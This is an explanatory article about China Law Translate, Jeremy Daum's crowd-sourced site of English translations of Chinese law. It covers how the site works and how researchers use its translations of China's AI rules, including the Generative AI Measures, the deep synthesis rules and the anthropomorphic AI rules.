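# China Law Translate: how Jeremy Daum's site translates Chinese law and how AI policy research uses it

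## What China Law Translate is and why Jeremy Daum founded it

China Law Translate is a free website that publishes English translations of Chinese laws, regulations and draft rules, with the Chinese originals and some commentary. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale Law School, founded it in 2013. *China Law Translate*, a short entry in the online magazine ChinaFile, describes the translations as unofficial and crowd-sourced, meaning that they have no legal force and that volunteers can write and correct them. The collection covers subjects from criminal procedure and labour law to internet rules, and researchers outside China who study the country's regulation of artificial intelligence often work from it.

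Daum came to translation from legal practice. According to *Jeremy Daum*, his speaker page for the Berlin technology conference re:publica, he took his law degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 2005 and has worked on civil rights and employment discrimination cases. He has also spent more than a decade in China on joint legal reform projects. His ChinaFile biography lists criminal procedure as his main research subject, especially how the system treats juveniles and mentally ill people, and mentions a book on American death penalty law that he co-wrote for Chinese readers. He left Beijing as the pandemic began and was back in the United States by March 2025, when The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* introduced him as a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center and a contributing editor of China Law Translate. For the site, he translates,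 corrects other people's translations and writes articles that explain individual laws and offences.

### How Chinese rules rank, and which text binds

The site's pages have a confusing range of titles, but a Chinese document's title matters less than who issued it. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, sets out which bodies may issue which documents and which document prevails in a conflict. The NPC's Standing Committee also makes laws, and the State Council is the central government.

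| Document | Issuer | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Below the Constitution, above everything else |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Below laws, above local regulations and all rules |
| Local regulation | Provincial and city people's congresses and their standing committees | Below administrative regulations |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, commissions and other central regulators | Below laws and administrative regulations, equal to other departmental rules |
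| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court, Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution office) | No stated rank in the Legislation Law |

Most of China's AI rules are departmental rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues them, often jointly with other ministries, under titles such as "measures" or "provisions". The Legislation Law requires that when a matter falls under two or more departments, they either write the rule together or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. A departmental rule must also implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without a basis in one of these it may not reduce the rights of citizens and organisations or add to their obligations. Readers therefore need to read the higher documents too to know how far a rule reaches.

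The title of a Chinese legal document can mislead readers about what type of law it is. The title of the *Provisions on the Submission of Tax-Related Information by Internet Platform Enterprises* of June 2025 suggests that a ministry issued them, but they are an administrative regulation. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) explains that this classification depends on whether the premier signed an Order of the State Council to promulgate the document. NPC Observer's guide to legislation notes that a few national statutes also carry the title "measures" or "regulations".

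Judicial interpretations are harder to rank among China's sources of law. The two issuing bodies use them to explain how courts and prosecutors should apply particular provisions. China Justice Observer's *Who Makes the Law in China* (2020) puts them on the same level as administrative regulations. Law Library of Congress' *Translation of National Legislation into English* (2012) describes them more loosely, as an additional source of law that guides trials nationwide. A reader who has the law without the interpretation misses much of the detail on how it works in practice.

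Many of the documents on the site are drafts for comment, which official bodies publish so that the public can respond before the text is final. For national laws, the Standing Committee must publish the draft and an explanation after the session that considers it, and must allow at least 30 days for comments, unless its Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. A bill normally goes through three sessions, so one law can have several public drafts. Agencies that draft administrative regulations generally have to allow 30 days as well. Drafts are not legally binding, but outsiders can use them to see what an agency intends while the wording can still change. For example, when the Ministry of Justice opened a revision of the State Council's drafting procedures for comment in June 2025, the scholar Jamie Horsley published an overview on China Law Translate before the comment period closed.

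Only the Chinese text has legal force. The Legislation Law designates the version in the relevant official gazette as the standard text for laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The Chinese edition of an administrative regulation prevails even over the official English translation, according to a 2003 State Council notice cited by the Law Library of Congress. An unofficial translation has still less standing. It can show readers what a rule is about, but an argument that depends on a single word has to be based on the Chinese text.

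### The problem in 2013

Daum founded the site in a year when people in his field, Chinese criminal procedure, had many new rules to learn. In a 2015 interview with the legal blog China Law & Policy, *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws*, he listed the main texts: the revised Criminal Procedure Law (290 articles), interpretations from the Supreme People's Court (548) and the Supreme People's Procuratorate (708), and the Ministry of Public Security's implementation regulations (376). Together they have 1,922 articles, less than a sixth of which are in the law itself.

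English readers had few sources for Chinese law. When the Law Library of Congress surveyed them in March 2012, it found that the NPC had last updated its English database in 2008 and that the newest entry in the Supreme People's Court's English collection dated from 2005. Several public interest groups offered free translations, but many had added nothing for five years or longer. The survey found no official English versions of judicial interpretations, and commercial databases carried only some of them in English. Two of the four long texts on Daum's list were judicial interpretations.

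People were translating the new documents separately. "We too often translate the same work", Daum told the blog, and he complained that colleagues rarely shared their translations in a useful way. Organisations would commission a translation for one meeting or case and then file it away, perhaps without realising that others needed it.

Daum wanted experts, students and anyone else interested to be able to contribute without a large commitment. He also wanted software to make the work easier, which led to a system for editing documents sentence by sentence. Finally, he wanted a forum where people could argue about accuracy, so the group could begin to settle on standard English for common legal terms that exist only in China. When asked why he built the site, he first said, "Pure selfishness–I use our translations constantly."

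The first aim was the hardest to meet. In a podcast interview published in full as The China Project's *How China's laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), Daum said he had underestimated how few people can translate Chinese law, which requires knowing both legal systems and both languages. Volunteers had worked on some documents, but few had stayed, and the site had gained many more readers than translators.

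### Why full texts, and which ones

By 2015 far more foreign scholars could read Chinese than a decade earlier, and far more Chinese lawyers could read English, so the blog's interviewer asked Daum whether anyone still needed translations. He replied that Chinese law had become more sophisticated. A quick summary might once have given readers the feel of a law, he said, but now they had to parse the wording and follow it through the interpretations and local implementing rules. The argument is strongest for texts like those on criminal procedure, where a summary of the law's 290 articles would leave out the 1,632 other articles that tell police, prosecutors and judges how to apply them.

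A more basic objection is that the wording of laws hardly matters in a state where the Communist Party stands above the courts. Kaiser Kuo, the podcast's host, raised this with Daum, citing Xinjiang, where by many reports the authorities had detained hundreds of thousands of people outside any legal procedure. Daum accepted that China lacks the rule of law in the sense that people can't enforce their rights against the government. But officials still govern through published rules, he said, and someone who follows those rules week by week is less often surprised by what happens next. Xinjiang's "de-extremification" regulations, for example, had listed behaviour that officials would treat as radical, such as growing an abnormally long beard. Daum could also show that the detentions had no basis in Chinese law, which allowed critics to put a precise question to the government. The government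 later revised the documents, though inadequately in his view. The regulations showed whom the policy targeted, but someone who read only the regulations would not have learned that mass detention was under way.

Daum's choice of documents follows from this interest in state power. Commercial databases already sold translations, but he told China Law & Policy that they concentrated on business and transactional law, while his site emphasised public law, which governs what the state may do to people. *Finding Chinese Law on the Internet* (Liu, 2021), a guide for legal researchers, supports his description of the commercial databases. Most of the full-text databases it covers are commercial, and one of them, from Wolters Kluwer, has separate modules for taxation, banking and insurance. China Law Translate's most visited pages in its first two years included drafts of a domestic violence law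 and a counter-terrorism law, which Daum thought other translators were unlikely to translate. Readers also came for his explanation of "picking quarrels", a vague offence that police have used to detain activists. By 2022 the site also covered labour and intellectual property law, so its coverage was not sharply separate from that of the commercial databases.

### The social credit example

Daum became known outside his field for his work on China's social credit system. In the popular account, the state monitors everything its citizens do and assigns each a single score. CHRGJ (2021), the human rights centre at New York University's law school, compared this picture to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* and called it far from reality. Daum (2018), in *Social credit overview*, quoted a speech in which US Vice President Mike Pence gave a similar account, describing "an Orwellian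 system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

Daum had started reading the social credit documents because, as a specialist in criminal procedure, he wanted to know whether the system let officials punish people without going to court. He concluded that it did not, and that almost everything he had read about it in the press was wrong. He found that "social credit" was a loose label for several programmes, which he sorted into financial credit, regulation and moral education.

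The financial part was meant to help people with no borrowing history get loans. The central bank let eight companies experiment with other kinds of data, including Ant Financial, whose Sesame Credit produced a score based largely on how people used its parent group's own services. The central bank never licensed any of the eight schemes as official credit reporting, because they predicted loan risk badly and rewarded customers for buying the companies' products, but journalists mistook Sesame Credit for a government pilot. Translation added to the confusion. In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System* (2018), Daum explained that the documents on the financial part use the word *zhengxin* rather than *xinyong*, the usual word for credit or trust. He translates *zhengxin* as "credit reporting" because it does not imply a score, and the central bank's own reports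 on individuals listed debts and assets without one.

Daum described the regulatory part, which had real consequences, as a sequence. Real-name registration first ties conduct to an identifiable person or company. Each agency then sets the standard for its own blacklist, usually a serious violation of the laws it enforces, with a warning list for lesser violations. Finally, agencies agree in memorandums to act against people on one another's lists. Daum counted 37 such memorandums in October 2018, all of them public. The best-known list, from the courts, covered people who could comply with a judgment against them but refused. They could not buy plane tickets or seats on the better trains until they complied, so Daum called the measure coercive rather than punitive.

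The educational part of social credit did include scores. A couple of dozen pilot cities ran point systems, but Daum found only small rewards for high scores and no real punishment for low ones. Shanghai had a voluntary app that gave points, but the city's social credit regulation mentioned neither the app nor any score. Daum told Kuo that by January 2022 the central authorities had made clear that no one should be punished based on such a score.

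Daum still thought the system could do harm. Real-name rules threaten the anonymity that dissenters need. The courts put a person who refused to make a formal apology on the same list as a company that refused to compensate children it had poisoned. Joint enforcement allowed penalties beyond those the law already set, and enforcing unjust laws more strictly made matters worse. China Digital Times quotes him calling the criteria for some regional blacklists "unnervingly vague". In Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019), he added that China has no independent courts or free press to slow government experiments with technology.

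Other scholars accept the correction but put more weight on the system that does exist. *A new paper by Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu* agrees that the system cannot work as the Orwellian tool of popular accounts, but considers it no less ambitious and transformative, and studies how the state publishes the names of people it deems untrustworthy. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, warned that local governments were applying the policy unevenly and that "credit" could become an arbitrary label with disproportionate punishments attached. That unevenness limits what Daum's method can establish, because a careful reading of the rules shows what officials may do but not what a particular city does. Verfassungsblog's *Seeing Like an Authoritarian State* objects on principle to any account of social credit as a purely technocratic project, separate from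 the regime that created it. Daum's 2018 phrase "pretty mundane regulatory law" is open to that objection, although his 2019 essay partly answers it.

The imagined score has also influenced AI law. Von Blomberg and Yu observe that the European Union presented it as something to oppose in its proposal for an AI regulation. Someone told Daum that the two things everyone involved was sure they wanted to ban were autonomous weapons and citizen scores like China's. He did not think the effort was wasted, because the mistaken picture had at least made European lawmakers consider what they did not want algorithms to do.

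## How a Chinese text becomes an annotated English page

Daum has described how the site works twice, at length in a 2015 interview with China Law & Policy and more briefly in a 2022 podcast transcribed by The China Project. He did not set out a procedure for choosing documents in either. By 2015 the site included not only laws and drafts but also court documents that foreign readers were likely to want, such as the verdict against the activist Xu Zhiyong. Daum was also asking other organisations to let him repost their existing translations.

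In 2015, any sentence that nobody had translated yet appeared in Chinese, so a document could go online before its translation was complete. About 20% of the traffic came from people in China who had their computers set to Chinese and were reading the laws in the original. Daum guessed that they used the site because other websites spread a law over several pages, which made it hard to search.

The site divided each document into translation units, usually single sentences. A volunteer opened the translation panel, clicked on a unit, typed a new version and approved it. Every visitor then saw the new wording, and Daum mentioned no editor who had to accept it first. The Living Library, an online collection of governance projects, reproduces the site's early instructions, which let people translate pieces "in any order or no order at all", from Chinese into English or the reverse. The instructions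 also warned that some texts might be incomplete or not very fluent. Small units suited people with little time, but neighbouring sentences could have different translators, even though a legal term needs the same English throughout a document.

The panel used software called Transposh, according to Transblawg's *Crowdsourced Chinese legal translation*, a blog post written when China Law Translate was new. Transposh works with WordPress, a common program for running websites, and allows both machine translation and translation by readers. Daum seems not to have used machine translation to fill gaps in legal texts, since in 2015 untranslated passages appeared in the original Chinese.

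The system recorded every change to every unit, so it was possible to restore the earlier wording if vandals rewrote a page. Contributors also got credit, because anyone could look up a unit's history and see what each logged-in user had done. Most people preferred to translate anonymously, without logging in. Someone who donated a complete translation could have a name or logo on the page. Daum wanted those texts to stay open to editing too, so he said he would probably also post a PDF of the original submission to keep readers from attributing later changes to the donor. Frequent users earned points for visiting and commenting, and could win badges or T-shirts.

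Readers who doubted a translation could correct it themselves or question it in the comments. They could also use Factlink to attach a margin note to a particular passage of a law.

### How many people took part, and what remains of the system

Daum said in 2015 that only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. Probably even fewer had used it to translate, because he also recommended it to people who just wanted to check the English against the Chinese. He didn't say how many visitors the site had.

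In early 2022, contributors could still edit translations sentence by sentence. Daum told podcast listeners that the site had a language switch at the bottom left of the browser window, with a translate mode under it for logged-in users. Turning this on put a small dot after every sentence, and clicking a dot opened a box with the original and a space for the translation. By then contributors needed an account, because, as Daum put it, "I do like to know who did the translations". This made edits easier to trace but ended the option of contributing anonymously, which most contributors had chosen in 2015.

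There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 The Wire China called the translations "open-source" without explaining who wrote them. Two entries in the online reference work Longterm Wiki, *Generative AI Interim Measures* and *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*, preserve parts of the site's pages as they stood on 20 March 2026. The copies include the translations and the material around them, but they don't show whether the editing panel still exists, because in 2022 only logged-in users could see it. Daum did not mention Factlink, the points or the badges in the 2022 podcast, and it is unclear what happened to them.

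No published source identifies who does most of the translating now. Both copied pages list the author only as "China Law Translate". Daum translates for the site and had few regular volunteers in 2022, so he may well do much of the translating himself, but this is an inference.

### What surrounds a translation

Each of the two copied pages opens with a block listing the date of promulgation, title, document number, expiry date, issuing bodies and a link to the Chinese source. On the page for the Generative AI Measures, China's 2023 rules for services that generate text, images and other content, the number and expiry date are blank. The block lists only three of the seven issuing bodies, in Chinese only, followed by "etc." Readers who don't know Chinese have to go to the end of the translation for the full list.

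The page also shows why the source link matters. It is dated 13 July 2023 at the top and gives 10 July as the date of promulgation. Under the last article, the measures take effect on 15 August. The seven agencies issued the measures on 10 July, and the CAC published the text on its website three days later. Commentators have confused the first two dates. The legal researchers Sun and Zeng write in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the text became public on 10 July, while *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, gives 13 July as the date the agencies issued it.

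The site put up pages for both sets of rules quickly. Its page for the Generative AI Measures is dated the day the CAC published them, and its page for the rules on recommendation algorithms is dated 4 January 2022, the day the CAC published those. These dates show when the pages went up, but not when the English was complete. The translation of the Generative AI Measures existed by 28 July 2023, the access date in the Australian National University's archive record for China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

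Paid services were not always slower, so the site's clearer advantage was that its version was free. By 18 July, the Library of Congress (2023) was quoting an English version from the subscription service Lexis China. Another subscription service, China Law & Practice, has a version by Mok (2023), dated 4 August and titled *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a different translation of the same Chinese title.

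Square brackets in the translation mark words the translator added. For example, the Generative AI Measures apply to services for the public "in the [mainland] PRC", where the added word makes clear that the rules do not cover Hong Kong or Macau. The brackets are not always used consistently. Later in the same article, "mainland" appears in round brackets, which the translation also uses for definitions in the original text, and in the algorithm rules the word has no brackets. Readers who need to know exactly what the Chinese contains can compare the two languages. Daum recommended using the translation panel this way in 2015, even for people with nothing to correct.

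Other material on the site explains the law or places it in context. Daum joked in 2015 that "China Law Translated" would be a better name, because the site also had commentaries, original articles and a newsfeed. Above the first article, the page for the Generative AI Measures links to a chart comparing the final rules with the draft and to a post on the main changes.

### The Generative AI Measures, draft and final

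The CAC released the draft measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to Sun and Zeng, it approved the final version internally on 23 May. It published that version jointly with six other agencies about seven weeks later.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has both texts in English. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a copy of China Law Translate's version of the final rules. Its *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains the draft and names no translator. Three of the differences between the two texts follow.

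| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects (Article 7) |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Article 2) | Services to the public, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public (Article 2) |
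| Prohibited output | Providers must filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining the model or similar methods (Article 15) | Providers must promptly stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining or similar measures, and report it, with no fixed deadline (Article 14) |

Small differences in wording between the English translations of the draft and final version may only reflect different translators. The draft's "veracity" of training data becomes "truth" in the final version, but the Chinese word is the same in both. The Chinese text did change, however, from ensuring the data's quality to taking measures to improve it.

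Comparing the draft with the final text shows that the CAC changed developers' duty over training data from achieving a result to making an effort. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations, and note that developers rely heavily on internet data, whose truth and accuracy they could not guarantee in practice. The CAC made a similar change to the rule on model output. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires effective measures to increase its accuracy and reliability.

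A company disputing what the final article requires could point out that the regulator considered a guarantee and dropped it, but this drafting history would not show how much effort is enough. Inside Privacy found it unclear how developers should carry out the duty or what documents would satisfy regulators. The CAC did not relax every requirement for training data, since both versions require consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

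The two texts also don't show why the CAC changed its mind. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) suggest that feedback from industry and legal experts played a part, and they name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies involved. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred what the companies' and lawyers' comments on the draft probably contained from their public statements. The final text moved in the direction those companies wanted, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

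The exemption appears in the final text, but readers need the draft to see that it was added. In AGORA's English version, the draft covers research and development as well as services to the public, so a laboratory with an unreleased model could have thought that the rules applied to it. Sun and Zeng see a smaller change. They treat service to "the public" as the test in both versions, and think the new paragraph partly answers their earlier question about whether the draft covered a system licensed to one private company for internal use. They also cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported internal use and supply between organisations of the exempt kinds.

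On either reading, the exemption has limits. Inside Privacy warned that its boundary could blur if regulators interpret "the public" broadly. The exemption also applies only to the Generative AI Measures. Sun and Zeng point out that China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (the official term for generating or altering media by algorithm) are not limited to services for the public. A company that reads only the Generative AI Measures could therefore wrongly conclude that its internal system is unregulated.

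The CAC dropped the three-month deadline for retraining from the final measures and added a duty to report to the authorities. Article 14 still requires providers to make corrections through measures such as "model optimization training". Sun and Zeng write that the final measures merely require providers to stop, remove and report illegal content, which leaves out the correction requirement that Inside Privacy's summary includes. Someone who had seen only the final text would not know that regulators had proposed a specific period. Its removal does not necessarily favour providers, because they can no longer count on having three months.

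The CAC added provisions as well as removing them. When the draft came out, Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* said it was unclear whether the rules would apply to foreign providers not specifically targeting the Chinese market. The final Article 20 lets the CAC ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against services from outside the mainland that break the rules. Sun and Zeng expect these measures to mean blocking access.

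Another deletion shows how easily people can confuse a draft with the final rule. The draft required users of generative AI services to provide their real identities, and the Library of Congress reported within days of publication that this language had been removed. Longterm Wiki still lists real-name verification as a requirement in the summary above its copy of the final text. The requirement may still apply, however, because the draft article based it on the Cybersecurity Law, a higher-ranking document that the CAC could not change by editing its own measures.

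The same caution applies to penalties. The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers that refused to correct violations or committed serious ones, while the final text has no figures. But under Article 21 of the final text, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other national laws, so a provider would have to read those laws to learn the possible penalties.

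## Who uses the AI translations, and for what

China Law Translate has published English versions of at least four sets of Chinese AI rules. It has also translated some of the drafts, including those of the deep synthesis rules and the Generative AI Measures.

| Rules on | Final text | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Published 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | Providers whose services can sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the authorities |
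| Deep synthesis | Issued 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | Issued 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Providers must use lawfully sourced training data and act against illegal output |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Issued 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Providers must add labels that people can see, and others in the file's metadata |

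It is less certain that the site has translated the newest rules, which cover anthropomorphic AI (services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users). Daum commented on the December 2025 draft of those rules.

China has issued separate rules for each new generation of AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A general AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but according to the paper, China had not yet passed one. Readers therefore have to piece together a company's duties from several documents that refer to one another.

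The labelling rules, for example, are spread across three documents, and someone who opened only one would miss part of the system. The Generative AI Measures require providers to label images and video in accordance with the deep synthesis rules. Article 17 of those rules lists what needs a conspicuous label, including synthetic voices, face swaps and text from services that imitate a human writer. The 2025 labelling measures set out where the labels go and what platforms must check. A platform must tell viewers that content is AI-generated if the file's metadata identifies it as such, that it might be AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and that it is suspected of being AI-generated if the platform merely detects traces of AI.

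### Databases and archives

The database AGORA stores the site's English text for three of the four sets of rules: the Generative AI Measures, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Each entry includes a credit to China Law Translate and a notice that the translation is unofficial and that AGORA's copy may lack the translators' notes. AGORA also adds a summary and sorts documents by theme, such as the governance strategies they use, which helps people compare Chinese rules with those of other countries.

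These additions can contain mistakes. AGORA's entry for the Generative AI Measures dates the proposal to 10 July 2024, a year after the enactment date printed next to it, but the CAC published the draft in April 2023. The summary above the text is machine-generated and labelled as not reviewed by an editor. The translation comes from China Law Translate, but researchers who take dates or descriptions from AGORA are relying on the database for them.

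AGORA's text of the recommendation algorithm rules follows a different translation, by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and uses DigiChina's title, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. China Law Translate's version of the labelling measures cites the same rules as the "Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services". A reader who searches AGORA for that exact title may not find the rules, or may take them for a separate document.

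The Australian National University deposited a PDF of the site's translation of the Generative AI Measures in its archive on 18 August 2023, according to the archive record. Because the site's translations can change after publication, a dated copy lets later readers check the English wording at the time. For the algorithm rules, the archive instead holds DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021).

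### Other translators

DigiChina has used the site's work in preparing its own. The CAC published draft deep synthesis rules on 28 January 2022, and a week later DigiChina published Creemers's translation, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). According to a note above the text, Graham Webster edited it "with reference to an alternative translation by China Law Translate". This is stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, because an editor consulted the site's English while editing another translation. It is unclear from the note whether any words changed as a result.

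DigiChina later added a note to the draft directing readers to China Law Translate for the final rules. For the recommendation algorithm rules, DigiChina translated the final text itself and linked to China Law Translate's version as an alternative. It corrected its translation on 28 February 2022, the day before the rules took effect, because Article 35 gave the starting year as 2021 instead of 2022. Readers who don't know Chinese have some chance of catching such an error by comparing two translations.

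### Analysis of drafts and new laws

Analysts of a new draft need a full English text within days. *China's New AI Regulations*, by Irene Zhang, appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 14 April 2023, three days after the CAC released the draft Generative AI Measures. It quotes the draft article by article, credits China Law Translate's full translation, and mentions that DigiChina had made another.

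Her argument relied on details that a short summary would probably have left out. She thought that giving providers three months to retrain a model after an offence might let regulators avoid shutting down too many products. She also judged that the Chinese company Baidu's vague disclosures about its ERNIE models were unlikely to satisfy the draft's requirement to describe training data. In July, the CAC dropped the three-month period from the final text, so her first point no longer applied.

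Zhang misread the draft even though she had a good English translation of it. She wrote that rules similar to those for images did not apply to AI-generated text. But the article she was discussing referred providers to the deep synthesis rules, and Article 17 of those rules already required labels on some generated text. She seems to have made the mistake because she didn't follow the cross-reference.

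ChinaTalk's writers were still using the site in November 2026, for a law that is not mainly about AI. *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) links to the site's translation of the law, which requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger use the text to find where the state would need AI. Article 31 mentions AI by name, Article 15 promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, and Article 52 requires local governments to build warning systems on a scale that Lopez and Ottinger think makes AI the most practical option.

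The translation could support only half of their argument, the part about what the law demands of officials. To judge whether AI can meet those demands, they had to test models themselves. The models they tried would still write hate speech when prompted in Kazakh or Mongolian, so they concluded that the law demands policing that the technology could not yet fully do.

### Research papers

Legal researchers sometimes need the exact wording of a law. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how technology and law can interrupt AI agents, quotes parts of Articles 14 and 21 of the Generative AI Measures from the site and labels the translation unofficial. In the quoted passage, Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service only where no other law covers the matter, and only if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. A paraphrase saying that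 regulators can suspend AI services would omit both conditions, which are the important part for a paper about the power to stop AI.

Other papers cite the site without quoting it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) lists three of the site's translations in its references, including the deep synthesis rules and the Generative AI Measures, and cites DigiChina for a model AI law drafted by Chinese experts. Such references show that researchers treat the site as a normal place to find Chinese rules, but not that its translations affected the papers' conclusions.

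A citation can also lead readers to the wrong version of a text. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) cites China Law Translate for the deep synthesis rules and DigiChina for other Chinese texts. Its entry for the Generative AI Measures names the seven agencies that issued the final version and links to the final Chinese text, but the English link goes to DigiChina's translation of the April 2023 draft. The entry for the recommendation algorithm rules also pairs a translation of the 2021 draft with the final Chinese text of 2022. China Law Translate had English versions of both final texts well before the paper came out. Readers who follow the paper's English links will find requirements that the CAC later changed, though this does not prove that the paper's analysis is wrong.

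### Governments, the press and the wider readership

The evidence for official use is older and less specific. In April 2015, the interviewer for China Law & Policy, a blog that disclosed it took part in the translation project, said that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the US Congress had cited the site. She did not identify the articles or documents. Daum replied that if the media and various governments found the translations useful, the site was making a contribution.

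All of this happened almost seven years before the first of the four AI rules, so it shows the site's general standing but not who uses its AI translations. At least one government body, the Library of Congress, used Lexis China's English translation of the Generative AI Measures instead. Even a citation in a congressional report would show only that whoever wrote it had read the translation. Showing an effect on policy would require tracing a decision back to the translated text.

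Daum also told the blog that traffic was fairly steady even though the site loaded slowly behind China's internet firewall. A fifth of that traffic came from people in China, but this figure also predates the AI rules, so it cannot show how many people read the AI pages or in which language.

### Daum as an interpreter of the rules

Journalists and analysts also ask Daum what he thinks the rules will do. In March 2025 the subscription magazine The Wire China interviewed him about how Beijing controls the country's AI industry. His clearest documented comment on an AI rule, about chatbots and suicide, came a year later.

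The CAC's draft rules on anthropomorphic AI, published on 27 December 2025, required a human to take over a chatbot conversation when the user clearly raised self-harm. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called this requirement striking and logistically complicated. They found the instinct behind it understandable but relayed Daum's objection that a user who believes a sensitive conversation is private might become more distressed when another person suddenly appears in it.

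Other readers were more favourable to the draft. Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, listed immediate human intervention among the draft's main requirements, along with reminders after two hours of continuous use. The disagreement is partly about an empirical question, whether an unexpected human helps someone in crisis or drives them away. The risk Daum raises is plausible, but Singer and Sheehan cite no data on how often it would occur.

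Singer and Sheehan may also have used the site's English. They write that the anthropomorphic AI draft required users' "independent consent" before a company could train models on their conversations. China Law Translate uses the same phrase in its deep synthesis translation, while DigiChina's translation of the deep synthesis draft uses "separate consent". The shared phrase is weak evidence that China Law Translate had also translated the anthropomorphic AI draft.

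The final rules appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that five departments issued them, including the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) compares the two versions and reports that the final one drops the mandatory human takeover. It includes its own translation of the final text.

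If a user develops extreme emotions, Article 13 now requires the provider to promptly generate comforting content and encourage the person to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit self-harm or suicide, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures", such as providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rules no longer require the company to bring in a human employee.

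This only partly answers Daum's objection. The final text does not require a stranger to enter the conversation, but someone outside it still learns what the user said, and a person who would have been upset by a stranger's arrival might be just as upset by a call to a parent. The duty to alert an emergency contact may also cover more people than it did in the draft. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft's requirement as an additional protection for minors and elderly people, whereas Article 13, in Geopolitechs' translation, applies to users in general.

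No published evidence shows that Daum's comment led the regulators to change the rule. Geopolitechs reports that AI specialists in China discussed the draft extensively, so the regulators could have heard similar objections at home. They also loosened several unrelated requirements, including by dropping a ban on chatbots that imitate an elderly user's relatives and limiting the special consent rule for training data to sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the CAC might soften the consent rule because it would hurt companies that train on users' conversations. Geopolitechs describes the changes as a pragmatic effort to give companies more flexibility, which would explain why the regulators dropped the mandatory takeover even if Daum had no influence.

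## Accuracy, coverage and funding

When China Law & Policy asked Daum in 2015 how he guaranteed accuracy, he replied, "Oh, hah, I don't." He said he and the volunteers did their best, he had corrected a few obvious mistakes more than once, and any reader could fix a mistake they saw. He also thought the site matched the paid services in quality.

Open correction works best on mistakes that people can see without knowing Chinese, such as typos and broken sentences. A wrong word in a fluent sentence stays hidden until someone compares it with the original, and in 2015 only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the panel that made comparison easy. Even visible mistakes can last for years. The first article of the site's translation of the Generative AI Measures, posted on 13 July 2023, gives their purpose as "so as promote the healthy development" of the technology. Longterm Wiki's copy shows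 that the typo was still there on 20 March 2026. The typo is harmless, but it is in the opening sentence of a page that databases and researchers use, where someone was most likely to notice and correct it.

DigiChina does more of its checking before publication, when at least one person other than the translators reads the text. Four named people translated the April 2023 draft of the same measures for DigiChina, and a fifth edited their work and consulted China Law Translate's version. DigiChina still makes mistakes, such as the wrong year in its translation of the algorithm rules.

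### The Generative AI Measures in Chinese and English

The site's translation is easiest to judge against the Chinese original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Two other English versions are useful for comparison. Lexis China, a subscription service, shows its translation free through Article 6. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, offers its translation, *China*, free of charge. The comparison uses the copy in AGORA for China Law Translate's wording after Article 3.

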